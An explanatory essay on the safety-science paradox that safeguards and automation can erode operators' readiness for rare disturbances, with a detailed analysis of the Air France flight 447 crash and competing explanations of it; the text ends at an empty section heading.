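# Why very safe systems can fail badly in unusual conditions

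## What the paradox claims and the terms it uses

An ultra-safe system is one whose disasters are extremely rare. Scheduled airline flight and nuclear power are the usual examples. The paradox of almost totally safe systems is the claim that the methods people use to make such a system very safe in normal conditions may leave it vulnerable in unusual ones. The name comes from safety science, the study of how accidents happen and how to prevent them. Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik (2017) developed the claim in detail in *Cognition, Technology, and Organizational Limits*, using the case of Air France flight 447, an airliner that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after a brief sensor fault left a startled crew to fly it by hand.

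Safeguards are the rules, procedures, checks and automatic protections that designers and managers use to keep a system within safe bounds. A disturbance is an event that takes the system outside the conditions they built those safeguards for. The paradox makes two claims, and a person can accept one while rejecting the other. The first is that safeguards reduce the number of disturbances. Hardly anyone disputes this, and Oliver and colleagues themselves credit cockpit automation with a significant share of the fall in aviation accidents. The second, which is the subject of nearly all the argument, is that safeguards reduce the readiness of the people who must handle the disturbances that remain. Readiness here means the ability to recognise a disturbance and respond well to it.

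The two claims describe opposite effects on the number of disasters. Disasters per year equal disturbances per year multiplied by the share of disturbances that people fail to contain. Suppose a system has 100 disturbances a year and its operators fail to contain 1 in 100, so it has one disaster a year. New safeguards then cut the disturbances to 10 a year. If the operators stay as good as they were, the system has a disaster every ten years on average. If lack of practice makes them fail 1 time in 20, it has one every two years, which is five times as many as if they had kept their skill but half as many as before the safeguards. The safeguards make things worse overall only if the operators fail more than 1 time in 10. So the paradox can be true of a system that safeguards have made much safer.

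A rise in the share of disturbances that end in disaster is, by itself, weak evidence that safeguards have weakened people's skills. Safeguards tend to stop the easy disturbances and leave the hard ones. Oliver and colleagues observe that a situation that defeats the designed protections is also likely to tax the people who back them up. The share could therefore rise even if no one had lost any skill.

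### Reliability and readiness

In its everyday sense, reliability means consistently doing what is expected. It is easy to mistake for readiness because the two look the same under normal conditions.

Suppose a woman drives to work every morning by following the spoken directions on her phone. She arrives on time for five years, and anyone looking at her record would call the arrangement reliable. Then a flood closes the bridge on a morning when the phone has no signal. She has made the trip more than a thousand times but doesn't know whether the next bridge is upstream or downstream. Her record didn't show this because she had never had to find her own way on any of those mornings. A long run of good results is good evidence of reliability but almost no evidence of readiness, unless something in the run tested it.

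Institutions that oversee dangerous work have mostly pursued reliability. In *Errors and Failures*, Gilbert, Amalberti and colleagues (2007) say the dominant view among the authorities in charge of hazardous activities is that safety depends on eliminating errors by applying rules strictly and checking closely that people follow them. They think this view is basically flawed, and that risk is controlled mainly through the ability of operators, working groups and organisations to make up for errors as they go along. The psychologist James Reason similarly criticised managers who treat variation in what people do as a defect to remove. In *Individual and Collective Mindfulness* (2008), he argues that people's timely adjustments preserve an imperfect system in an uncertain world, so managers who confine people to behaviour judged safe in advance undermine one of the system's most important safeguards.

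Researchers disagree, however, about what "reliability" means. Karl Weick and his colleagues, who study high reliability organisations (hazardous organisations with remarkably few accidents), reject the idea that reliability means unvarying routine. Reason reports that in the organisations they admire, activity varies while alertness to unpleasant surprises stays constant. By this definition, readiness is part of reliability, and the driver with the phone was never reliable. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue that this school confuses reliability with safety, because employees can do their jobs very consistently in pursuit of another goal, such as meeting a deadline, and make the system more dangerous by doing so. They add that components can interact unsafely even when none has failed. Flight 447 is a fairly good example.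 In their plain-language summary, *The limits of almost totally safe systems*, Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik note that the technology worked as programmed throughout, apart from the temporary icing of the speed sensors.

### Where the idea comes from

The core of the argument is older than its name. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) pointed out that designers who try to eliminate the unreliable human operator still leave that operator the tasks they cannot think how to automate. It added that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely have to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. A year later the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose work on accidents began with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argued in *Normal Accidents* that some systems will have disasters whatever their managers do, because their parts interact in ways nobody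 can foresee and affect one another too quickly for anyone to intervene (tight coupling). Perrow's conclusion does not depend on anybody losing a skill, which sets it somewhat apart from the other work described here. Reason had meanwhile described elaborate layers of defence as an enormous engineering achievement that also makes a system opaque to the people who control it, and Reason's *Safety paradoxes and safety culture* (2000) treated the matter openly as a paradox. In 2001 René Amalberti, a French physician who studies how people work with machines, published the article on "almost totally safe" transport systems from which the paradox takes its name. He claimed that accident rates in such systems level off at a very low floor. Elvik, in a later paper on Norwegian railways, took up his further question of whether a very safe system runs short of the information it would need to improve.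 *Organizing at and Beyond the Limits* (Farjoun and Starbuck, 2007), which came from the study of organisations, gave a general account of what happens when an organisation attempts more than it can do, and Oliver and colleagues connected that account to the paradox ten years later. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's kind of irony, a solution that enlarges the problem, from automation to training, procedures and design.

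### Imposed limits and capability limits

The idea of organisational limits grew out of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. In a book on the disaster, Starbuck and Farjoun concluded that one cause was that NASA had reached the limits of what any organisation can do, whether by its own choice or under pressure from others. According to Oliver and colleagues, NASA had 211 performance targets to meet and had publicly committed to completing the core of the International Space Station by February 2004. It was also presenting the shuttle as an operational vehicle when it was still experimental, with anomalies to resolve after every flight. When a piece of foam struck Columbia, managers classified the strike as a maintenance issue for after the landing, and the engineers who worried most about it struggled to be heard. NASA no longer had the capacity to notice, interpret and act on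 the foam strike while attending to everything else.

Every organisation is limited in the range, amount, duration and quality of what it can do with its current capabilities. The limits may come from what its members perceive, from its policies, from its technology or from its surroundings. An organisation that tries to exceed its limits gets surprises, which Farjoun and Starbuck say include remarkable discoveries as well as serious accidents. They also claim that although some limits arise from the nature of people or machines, nearly all result from rather arbitrary decisions about capacities, systems and structures, which would mean that most could have been set differently.

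Oliver and colleagues sort limits by where they originate. An imposed (exogenous) limit is a restriction placed on people from outside by automation, rules or physics. A capability (endogenous) limit is the most that people or an organisation can do with the skill, knowledge and attention they have. On a wet bend, for example, the posted speed is an imposed limit, while the highest speed at which a particular driver can still hold the car is a capability limit. The paradox is that imposed limits reduce the risk of error but may, over time, also lower the capability limits of the people who work inside them. The natural response to an accident is to tighten the rules, but Oliver and colleagues conclude that, if their theory is correct, this will probably further degrade people's ability to handle disturbances unless someone takes active steps to prevent it.

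Whether a limit counts as imposed depends on the point of view. A project team's budget and deadline are imposed on the team, but the company uses them to coordinate work and control costs, so they help determine what the company can do.

Technology is the most awkward case because it can raise a person's capability limit and impose a limit on them at the same time. A clerk's data-entry program raises the capability limit by storing and processing more than the clerk ever could. It also imposes a deliberate limit, because it won't move to the next screen until the clerk has typed a valid value. (Other restrictions are side effects of a designer keeping the program cheap or simple.) Cockpit automation also does both, with far more at stake. It limits the pilots by blocking dangerous manoeuvres. It also adds to what the crew can do by relieving them of scanning many instruments and flying by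 hand, which lowers the risk that they make a mistake through overload.

Automation that both keeps a crew out of danger and reduces their workload can stop doing both at once. The crew can then suddenly do things that the automation prevented a moment before, and they have less attention to spare for noticing the change. The physical limits stay the same. An aircraft that leaves its flight envelope, the combination of speeds, angles and air densities in which it can remain in flight, will fall whether or not software had been keeping it inside.

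Oliver and colleagues concede that limits outside aviation are often less strict. A bank that breaches a regulator's capital requirement, for example, may get a concession, a government rescue or new terms from its creditors. An aircrew has no such way back, which is a reason for caution in applying lessons from the cockpit elsewhere. They also suspect that the erosion itself is weaker where people can safely learn by trial and error.

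### Where the views part

People who agree on all these terms still disagree about whether safeguards weaken people and, if so, whether that weakening causes more deaths than the safeguards prevent. They also disagree about whether the argument applies to machines too fast for a human fallback, in which people take over when automation fails or reaches its limits.

A single accident cannot show whether safeguards weaken the people who rely on them. A crew that failed to handle a disturbance may have lost a skill through disuse, may never have acquired it, or may have faced something that even a well-practised crew could not have handled. Telling these apart requires comparing the same people before and after a machine takes over part of their work, or comparing similar people who rely on machines to different degrees.

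Knowing what causes these accidents would not settle whether automation saves lives overall. Someone can hold that automation erodes flying skill and also that airlines should automate more, as long as automation prevents more accidents than the erosion permits. Oliver and colleagues write that automation contributes "hugely" to the safety record of modern commercial aviation, and they do not claim that it does net harm. Their concern is with the infrequent disasters that still occur. Critics who want better design and more automation are therefore not always contradicting them. The disagreement is over whether further effort to address those disasters should go into removing the disturbances or preparing people to meet them.

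The paradox, as Bainbridge and her successors framed it, assumes that a person could in principle step in. That person needs a recovery window, the time between the start of a disturbance and the point after which nobody can prevent the harm. The emergency on Flight 447 lasted 4 minutes and 23 seconds, long enough for a correct response to have saved the aircraft. Bainbridge also considered failures that develop within a few seconds, too quickly for a person to step in. She thought these required a reliable automatic response, however much it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she advised against building the process.

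## The loss of Air France flight 447 and the rival readings of it

Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009. Early the next morning it crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Searchers took almost two years to find the wreck, under 3,900 metres of water, and nearly everything known about the last minutes comes from the two flight recorders they recovered. The main account of the recorder data is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French agency that investigates civil air accidents. Oliver and colleagues used that report and a book by Bill Palmer, an Airbus A330 pilot, to split the flight into three phases, divided by the loss of airspeed readings and the stall. This division is useful because most of the competing explanations of the accident explain one phase better than another.

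### Before the sensors iced over

The aircraft, an A330, carried three pilots because the planned duty was too long for two. The captain, Marc Dubois, had 10,988 flying hours. Of the two co-pilots, David Robert had 6,547 hours and Pierre-Cédric Bonin, the youngest pilot at 32, had 2,936, including 807 on this type of aircraft. At about 2:00 (all times are UTC), with a belt of tropical storms ahead, Dubois left the cockpit for his rest period, with Bonin flying and Robert beside him.

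Bonin was uneasy about the weather. He had suggested climbing above the cloud several times, but the air was too warm, and the aircraft still too heavy with fuel, to go above about 37,500 feet. Dubois dismissed the suggestion and gave no clear instruction. According to Oliver and colleagues, most other flights in the area that night went around the worst of the storm. Flight 447 turned only 12 degrees to the left, at Robert's suggestion, a few minutes after Dubois had gone.

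It was also unclear who was in command. Bonin was the captain's official stand-in, but Robert was more experienced and was sitting in the captain's seat. The BEA concluded that once the trouble started, the lead quickly passed to Robert without either of them saying so. The regulations required no special training for two co-pilots left to run a flight without their captain.

The trouble started in the pitot tubes, small forward-facing probes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. Computers calculate the airspeed from the difference between this pressure and that of the surrounding air. The A330 has three tubes, each feeding a separate speed calculation and each with an electric heater to keep ice out. But some storm clouds at high altitude hold so many ice crystals that they collect inside the tube faster than the heater can melt them. Crews see no ice on the outside of the aircraft,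 because the crystals bounce off. The pressure in the tube drops and the indicated speed falls sharply, usually for a minute or two, until the crystals thin out and the heater melts the ice.

In the BEA's example at 35,000 feet, ice reduces the measured Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound) from 0.8 to 0.3. The indicated airspeed then falls from 272 knots to 97, although the aircraft has not slowed. The altimeter reading also drops by about 300 feet, because the computers use the Mach number to correct it.

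Three pitot tubes protect an aircraft well against the failure of one, but much less well against ice crystals, which can block all three within seconds of one another. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause defeats several safeguards at once.

### The minute to the stall

At 2:10:05 the speed readings stopped agreeing, and the computers disconnected the autopilot, as designed. A few seconds later they disconnected the autothrust, which sets engine power. They also switched the flight controls from normal law to alternate law. A control law is the set of rules the computers use to turn the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces on the wings and tail.

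Normal law keeps the aircraft within its flight envelope, so even a pilot who holds the stick fully back cannot stall it. A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. The air stops following the wing's upper surface, lift falls, and the aircraft sinks until someone lowers the nose. Alternate law removes the stall protection and leaves only a warning, a synthetic voice that calls out "stall". Flight 447 stayed in alternate law until it hit the sea, although the correct airspeed readings had returned long before.

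The crew had little room for error, because an A330 in cruise flies at an angle of attack only about 1.5 degrees below the one that triggers the stall warning. But they also needed to do very little. When the BEA simulated about the first 50 seconds with no pilot input, the aircraft kept rolling gradually, while its pitch and altitude hardly changed.

Bonin took the controls. The aircraft had begun to roll to the right, and he overcorrected, so it rocked from side to side for about 30 seconds. He also pulled the stick back, which raised the nose to 11 degrees above the horizon. Nobody knows why, but Oliver and colleagues suggest he may have been responding to the false drop on the altimeter. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, Robert said that they had lost the speeds. He saw that they were climbing and told Bonin several times to go back down. Bonin lowered the nose somewhat,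 but not enough to stop the climb. By about 45 seconds he had the roll under control, the nose was at 6 degrees and the angle of attack was just under 5 degrees. The aircraft was still flying normally, and the speed on Robert's display was already correct again.

Then the stall warning began to sound continuously. The crew set the engines to full power and Bonin pulled the nose up again. Within six seconds the aircraft was probably shaking at a level that Airbus's own pilots, in later test flights, considered a deterrent to going further. At 2:11:07, just over a minute after the autopilot disconnected, all three airspeed displays correctly showed about 185 knots, some 90 less than before the climb. The aircraft peaked at 37,924 feet and began to fall.

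### The fall

By now the sensor fault was over, and the engines and controls were working. The crew had a little over three minutes to get the aircraft out of a stall, which required one of them to push the nose down and keep it down.

Robert took the controls at 2:11:37, and Bonin took them back almost at once without saying so. Dubois returned to the cockpit five seconds later and could not work out what was happening either. The aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose above the horizon, and its wings were meeting the air at an angle of more than 40 degrees. According to Oliver and colleagues, Bonin thought the shaking meant they were flying too fast. He cut the power and extended the speed brakes, and Robert immediately overruled him.

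As the aircraft passed 10,000 feet, Robert and Bonin were moving their sticks against each other. The other two understood only when Bonin said he had been holding the nose fully up "for a while". Dubois told him not to climb, but this was about 50 seconds before impact and the aircraft was already too low to recover. It hit the water at 2:14:28, 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, with its nose still 16 degrees up. The synthetic voice had called out "stall" 75 times, and none of the three pilots had acknowledged it.

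### What the cockpit showed the crew

The behavior of the stall warning may be part of the reason. The warning relies on angle-of-attack sensors, which need enough airflow to read correctly. To prevent false alarms, the designers had the computers reject the sensors' readings whenever all three measured airspeeds were below 60 knots. Flight 447 fell so steeply that too little air entered the pitot tubes from the front, and the measured speeds dropped below 60 knots. The warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds. It stopped just as Dubois came in, when the aircraft was more deeply stalled than at any earlier point.

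About half a minute later Bonin correctly pushed the stick forward. The angle of attack decreased, the measured speeds became valid again, and the stall warning restarted. Oliver and colleagues say this happened twice and suggest that it may have persuaded the crew that lowering the nose was making things worse. It is hard to know how much this mattered. The BEA counted ten restarts of the warning after 2:11:45 and could match only two of them to Bonin's stick inputs.

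The ice had also interfered with the stall warning earlier. The angle of attack that triggers the warning depends on the Mach number, so when all three Mach readings collapsed, the threshold rose to about 10 degrees. The BEA calculated that the warning should have sounded for about four more seconds during Bonin's first pull on the stick. Instead, he heard two short bursts that stopped by themselves, much as a false alarm would.

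The flight director may also have misled Bonin. It is a pair of crossbars on each pilot's main display that shows which way to steer to follow the selected path. The bars vanish when the computers reject the airspeed readings and return automatically when two readings agree. At first they directed Bonin back towards 35,000 feet. Then, 21 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, they reappeared with a new target, a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, and later with one of 1,400 feet a minute. Bonin's own nose-up inputs had produced these targets, so following the bars would have prolonged his mistake. Oliver and colleagues estimate that the bars were visible for about two minutes and called for a climb for at least three-quarters of that time. Palmer thought it quite possible that Bonin was following them, though the flight recordings cannot confirm this or rule it out. The procedure for unreliable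 airspeed requires pilots to switch the flight director off, but the crew did not.

Robert could not easily see what Bonin was doing with his stick and had to work it out from what the aircraft did. On an Airbus, each pilot has a small stick on the outer side of the seat, and moving one does not move the other. If both pilots use their sticks at the same time, the computers combine the inputs and a voice announces "dual input". In a cockpit with linked control columns, Robert would have felt his own column move back towards him.

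Bonin seems to have feared flying too fast, so two smaller features of the displays matter. No instrument showed the angle of attack directly. An arrow beside the airspeed predicts the speed ten seconds ahead. It probably showed a marked acceleration at about the time the continuous stall warning began, because the measured speed had just jumped back to its true value. The BEA adds that pilots' training emphasized dangers of high speed that modern wings have mostly removed, while pilots considered stalls familiar and well understood.

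### A fault the companies already knew about

Air France received its first A330s in 2001 with an early model of pitot tube made by the French company Thales. When an improved model became available in 2007, the airline decided to fit it only when an old tube failed, because its long-haul aircraft had had no trouble of this kind.

Between May 2008 and March 2009, Air France captains filed nine reports of unreliable airspeed in cruise, seven of which mentioned a stall warning. Two captains added that the failure could unsettle a crew by presenting several problems to make sense of at once. After the accident, the airline searched its flight data and found six more incidents that no captain had reported through the safety system.

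According to the BEA, Air France began telling Airbus about these incidents in July 2008, and in the autumn it asked whether the improved tube would help. Airbus replied that it probably would not, because Thales had developed it for heavy rain rather than ice crystals, and that no available tube could remove the risk entirely. In November Air France suggested trying a rival manufacturer's tube, and Airbus agreed to look into it. In April 2009, after two more incidents, Airbus passed on a Thales study which found that the improved tube seemed to do significantly better in ice. Airbus offered a trial in service, but Air France decided to replace the tubes on its whole A330 and A340 fleet.

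At a safety meeting on 19 May, the airline treated its monitoring of the incidents as closed because of that decision, although no aircraft yet had the new tubes. The first batch arrived on 26 May, six days before the crash. Mechanics modified the first aircraft on 30 May, but the one used for flight 447 still had the original tubes.

In the meantime, safety depended on the pilots. Air France's safety staff interviewed most of those who had reported incidents, found that none had lost control, and judged in the autumn of 2008 that the fault posed no immediate threat to safety. The BEA found no complete written assessment behind that judgement. A note to pilots in November described six of the incidents and gave some general advice but did not repeat the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Airbus advised that the memorised emergency actions applied only when safety was in danger, which it did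 not think was the case in cruise.

The crew had little relevant training. Each of the three pilots had practised a loss of airspeed once in an A330 simulator, Bonin less than four months before the accident. The exercise took place just after take-off, with the controls in normal law and no alarms sounding. No simulator programme can cover every phase of flight, and Airbus and Air France had chosen this setting because they considered the cases close to the ground the most critical. But the exercise had little in common with what the crew met over the Atlantic, at high altitude, in alternate law and with one alarm after another.

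### How other crews came through

The strongest evidence of what pilots had to do to handle the fault comes from crews who survived it. The BEA studied thirteen other cases of unreliable airspeed in cruise on A330s and A340s, from five airlines. The autopilot disconnected in all of them, and the stall warning sounded in nine. In one case the speed reading was wrong continuously for 3 minutes and 20 seconds, more than three times as long as on flight 447. All thirteen aircraft stayed within their flight envelopes. The crews stayed within about a thousand feet of their altitude, apart from some deliberate descents after a stall warning.

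It is doubtful that the thirteen crews knew what to do and the crew of flight 447 did not. As far as the BEA could tell from the recordings and the pilots' accounts, none of the thirteen carried out the procedure for unreliable airspeed, not even the part they were supposed to know by heart. None switched off the flight director, and four did not correctly identify the problem. The BEA also compared seventeen crews' accounts of similar events, two of which were among the thirteen. Many of these pilots were surprised by the stall warning and tended to think it was inconsistent with everything else they could see. They came through mainly because they held the aircraft steady or descended slightly, and the airspeed readings returned.

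An A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM had come closer to disaster in November 2003. When ice blocked at least two of its tubes and the autopilot disconnected, both pilots pulled back, one of them as far as the stick would go. The stall warning sounded several times. The crew responded by pushing forward, at one point hard enough to throw anyone without a seat belt at the ceiling, and the aircraft stayed within 600 feet of its altitude. Bonin was therefore not the only pilot whose first instinct was to pull back, but the crew of flight 447 kept pulling after the warning sounded.

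These cases show that crews could survive the fault without the skill or procedure the companies were relying on. They also help explain why nobody at Air France was more alarmed. A crew that barely disturbed the aircraft would be fine whether or not it understood what had happened, so the safe outcomes showed little about whether crews were prepared.

Air France alone eventually knew of 16 such events, 15 of which ended safely. If these were a fair sample, the best estimate of the chance of losing the aircraft would be 1 in 16, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 in 600 to 3 in 10. The true figure is probably lower, because a crash always comes to light and a harmless event may not. Investigators know an unusual amount about this fault, but the share of disturbances that crews fail to contain is still close to unknown.

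### Four explanations

Oliver and colleagues read the accident as a case of automatic protection making pilots less able to cope without it. Long-haul pilots rarely fly by hand at cruising altitude, and under normal law they have almost no chance of stalling. A crew with that experience may have been unable to believe the spoken stall warning. The best support for this in the BEA's material comes from an internal Air France commission that looked back over two decades of incidents. It found in 2006, before the accident, that the flying skills of long-haul pilots were sometimes weak and that a loss of general aeronautical knowledge was very noticeable. Dubois's confusion also fits this reading, because he was confused even though he had far more experience than Bonin and his training had included a stall at 33,000 feet. However, he entered the cockpit just as the warning stopped.

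But nobody had measured how well these three men could fly by hand before they spent years with automation. Bonin qualified on the A320, another highly automated Airbus, in 2004 and moved from there to the A340 and A330, so he may never have practised high-altitude handling enough to have much skill to lose. He did hold a glider licence, though, and glider pilots learn about stalls early. The recorders also don't show whether a crew with sharper skills would have been less startled.

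People who blame the cockpit design can point to specific features that gave the crew wrong or missing information at specific moments, without needing a theory about how years of automation affect pilots. The BEA also cites research in which people under heavy workload favoured what they could see over what they could hear, to the point of missing critical alarms. This probably happened with the stall warning, which the other displays seemed to contradict. But Bonin first pulled back on the stick before the flight director had displayed any command to climb, and the stall warning then sounded for most of a minute before the 60-knot rule silenced it. Apart from the early warnings that the ice cut short and the misleading speed arrow, the design explains why the crew failed to escape the stall much better than it explains how they got into it.

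The case against the companies relies on dated documents, not on guesses about the pilots' state of mind. Both companies knew that the tubes iced up, that the stall warning often sounded when they did, and that some captains found the result disorienting. They relied on a procedure that hardly any crew used and on an exercise that didn't resemble the events captains were reporting. This seems the most damaging part of the record, because the companies could change a briefing or a simulator session without waiting for a supplier to deliver parts. The case is weaker on the tubes themselves. Until April 2009, Air France's expert advice was that the improved model would probably make no difference, and the airline acted within weeks once that advice changed.

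The BEA's list of the events that led to the accident includes the pilots' inappropriate control inputs, their failure to connect the loss of airspeed readings with the right procedure, and their failure to recognise the stall. These errors are not in serious doubt. The aircraft would have been fine for at least the first minute if Bonin had left the stick almost alone, and Robert was telling him to descend. It is harder to say what the errors explain. The BEA's specialists in human performance asked whether another crew would have done the same, since the answer affects what needs changing. Better selection or supervision might be enough if only this crew would have failed, but replacing the crew changes little if many others would have failed too. The evidence from other cases is mixed. No other crew in the BEA's study stalled, but none followed the procedure either, and the TAM pilots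 began with the same mistake.

These explanations are compatible. An airline can neglect training because it trusts the automation, and poor displays do the most harm to a crew with little practice.

### The verdicts

The courts had to decide only whether Air France and Airbus were criminally liable. In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. It found that both had been negligent but was not certain that their negligence had caused the crash. On 21 May 2026 the Paris appeal court convicted both, calling them "solely and entirely responsible", and fined each the maximum of €225,000. Any further appeal goes to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, which rules on points of law and does not rehear the evidence.

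A criminal court decides who must answer for a death, whereas the BEA states that its investigations do not aim to apportion blame or liability. The appeal court's words are therefore hard to reconcile with the list of pilot errors only if both are read as statements about physical causes. A company can bear the whole legal responsibility for putting a crew in a position where an error was likely, even though Bonin's inputs stalled the aircraft. The conviction also does not show that automation had eroded the pilots' skills, since a company can be guilty of failing to train people who never had the skill.

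### What one accident can decide

According to Oliver and colleagues, the handling of the tubes rested on a working assumption that the old ones, backed up by pilots following a procedure, were safe enough until the new ones arrived. Flight 447 refuted that assumption, since a single accident is enough to refute a claim that something will not happen.

Investigators cannot sensibly assign a percentage of the blame to training, or to any other cause, if removing any one of several causes might have prevented the crash. With new pitot tubes, the airspeed readings might never have failed. With a simulator session at high altitude, Bonin might have held the nose level, and with linked sidesticks, Robert might have noticed sooner that Bonin was raising it. A single crash also cannot show how common this crew's weakness was among other crews.

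A second accident doesn't help distinguish between the four suspected causes of the loss of flight 447, because all four were present again. In December 2014 Indonesia AirAsia flight 8501, an Airbus A320, crashed into the Java Sea with 162 people on board. A cracked solder joint in the unit that limits rudder movement had been setting off a caution in the cockpit. The crew tried to clear it by cutting power to two computers, which disconnected the autopilot and put the controls into alternate law. The co-pilot pulled back, and the aircraft climbed steeply to about 38,000 feet, stalled and fell while the captain and co-pilot made opposing inputs on their sticks. Ice in the pitot tubes played no part, so this kind of accident can happen without it. But flight 8501 also had unlinked sidesticks, pilots used to the protection of normal law, a fault that had appeared in the maintenance records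 23 times that year, and a co-pilot who pulled when he should have pushed.

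## The view that safeguards wear away the ability to handle surprises

Flight 447 is the usual illustration of the paradox, but Bainbridge worked out the core of the argument in 1983, 26 years before the crash. She was writing about control rooms in process industries, such as chemical plants, with a few examples from the cockpit. Amalberti, Reason, and Oliver and colleagues later added to the argument, which now describes a cycle. Automation takes over the routine work that kept people skilled, and people lose their feel for where danger begins. Neither loss is noticeable while results are good. Then a disturbance comes, and the automation hands back control at the hardest moment. The organisation responds by tightening its safeguards, and the cycle starts again.

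### What the designer leaves to the operator

Bainbridge defined an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect. She had the designer's expectations in mind. A designer who sees operators as unreliable and inefficient will try to automate them out of the system. But designers make errors too, and Bainbridge thought these could be a major source of operating problems. The operator also keeps every task that the designer could not work out how to automate. Designers don't choose these tasks to suit people's abilities, and they may give little thought to helping operators do them.

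The operator's remaining work is mostly to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that both tasks are much harder than they look.

Taking over requires skill with the controls. Bainbridge cited studies showing that an experienced process operator can move a plant smoothly to a new output level with very few adjustments, while a beginner makes the output swing above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, especially the fine judgement of how far to move a control and when, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a beginner again. If she takes over and the process starts to swing, she can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or she has misjudged her last adjustment, and correcting her own mistakes adds to her work. (Bonin's overcorrections on flight 447 looked much like this.) Something is usually wrong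 when a person has to take over, so she needs to be more skilled and less busy than average.

The operator also needs to understand the process well enough to invent a response to a fault she has never seen. People recall knowledge easily only if they use it often. To illustrate this, Bainbridge asked readers to think of a subject they had passed an exam in at school and had not thought about since. People also build understanding by acting and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Written procedures cannot cover every case, and Bainbridge found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

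Even a well-practised operator needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who responds to an alarm in a plant that has been running itself has no such time and has to act on very little information. Practice would not remove this handicap, which is easy to mistake for lost skill because both make a person slow and hesitant.

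Watching is no easier. According to research Bainbridge cited, even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch something for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Designers therefore add automatic alarms, but somebody has to notice when an alarm has failed. Asking operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Hollnagel and Dekker add that unskilled supervisors would not know what they were looking at or what to look for.

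Companies install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working properly. Bainbridge wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." When a computer considers more factors and works faster than the operator, nobody can follow its decisions as it makes them. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable, using the same judgement that the company had thought inadequate.

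The damage may take a generation to appear. The first people to supervise an automated plant have usually run it by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated systems of her day were "riding on their skills". Later operators would never have had those skills. If she was right, a company's first ten years with a new system are a poor guide to the next ten. Managers may see no harm from automation only because they still employ people who learned the job without it.

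Bainbridge supported this reasoning with scattered studies and did not measure how much skill operators lose or how quickly. One of her examples suggests that the loss is avoidable. She knew of an automated plant where the operators would turn off the automatic control at night and run the process themselves unless a manager was there. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to the people who have it. But manual control also gave the operators practice, which the managers prevented by being there.

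### Losing the feel for the edge

Amalberti was concerned with what people know about the boundary of safe operation. Oliver and colleagues quote a 1998 chapter in which he wrote that protective measures reduce operators' experience of the system and muddle the "protective signals when approaching boundaries", operators' confidence, and their awareness of what they know.

Driving on ice is a fair comparison. A driver who learned in an old car on icy roads recognises the slight lightness in the steering that comes before a skid, but one whose car has always corrected skids electronically may never have noticed it. She may also think she drives well on ice, because she has never had to correct a skid herself.

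More routine practice would not necessarily restore this knowledge. A pilot who flies by hand on calm days keeps up the skills Bainbridge worried about but never comes near a stall. To learn what the approach to a stall feels like, the pilot has to either fly close to one, which the rules and protections exist to prevent, or use a simulator that reproduces it faithfully. Boundary knowledge is therefore probably harder to restore than manual skill.

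Amalberti had been a regulator as well as a researcher, and until 1999 he headed safety and human factors at the Joint Aviation Authorities, a European aviation body. In *Navigating Safety*, Amalberti (2013) separates controlled safety, which comes from regulations and standard methods, from managed safety, which comes from operators' expertise. In his account, regulators increase controlled safety but make the system more rigid. They standardise people as well as equipment, which leaves operators less able to adapt to surprises.

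Amalberti, in *Approaches to Safety*, a set of slides, writes the idea as a sum:

total safety = rule-based safety + managed safety

Most of the total comes from the second term in a craft industry and from the first in an ultra-safe system. Training follows the same pattern. Himalayan mountaineers and wartime combat pilots learn from experts and learn their own limitations. Ultra-safe industries train people "only inside the tube", meaning for the operations the organisation expects, and do not permit improvisation.

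Amalberti's comparison also shows why few people would want to give up safeguards to regain the ability to handle surprises. Himalayan mountaineers are expert in extreme conditions, yet his chart of fatal risk puts their activity among the very unsafe ones, with civil aviation and nuclear power at the opposite end.

The sum helps distinguish the two sources of safety, but it isn't a measurement, because nobody has a common unit for rules and a pilot's judgement. Amalberti also claims that significant safety improvements are "always detrimental" to the managed part. That is much stronger than anything Bainbridge argued, and a single industry that tightened its rules while keeping its people's expertise would refute it.

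### Why nobody notices

As explained earlier, a good record shows little about readiness. Oliver and colleagues go further, saying that extensive automation both degrades pilots' skills and hides the degradation. While the autopilot is flying, the flight is equally smooth whether or not the pilot has forgotten how to fly by hand.

Citing Amalberti and Reason's *Safety paradoxes and safety culture*, Oliver and colleagues argue that people also stop asking questions when a system runs continuously well within its limits, because they have nothing to challenge. Their awareness of the situation weakens, and this shows up in a "brutal audit", an unexpected event that tests how well they can cope. Oliver and colleagues think executives run the same risk when they hand operations over to units that largely follow established protocols.

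Automation can hide faults in the plant as well as weaknesses in its operators. Bainbridge pointed out that an automatic controller may "camouflage" a developing fault by correcting for its effects. Suppose a tank starts to leak and the controller opens the inlet valve further to keep the level steady. The level gauge looks normal until the valve is fully open. Then the level starts to drop, and the operator takes over a plant that has been leaking for hours. She concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously, and added that a display ideal for normal conditions can hide the start of abnormal ones.

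Amalberti expects future accidents to happen even though regulations to prevent them already exist. In these accidents, investigators may find no identifiable error and no real breakdown, but every component will have weakened a little. The organisation will have relied entirely on reassuring procedures and gained confidence from them, while tolerances widened and people lost the expertise to manage difficult situations.

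### When the protection goes

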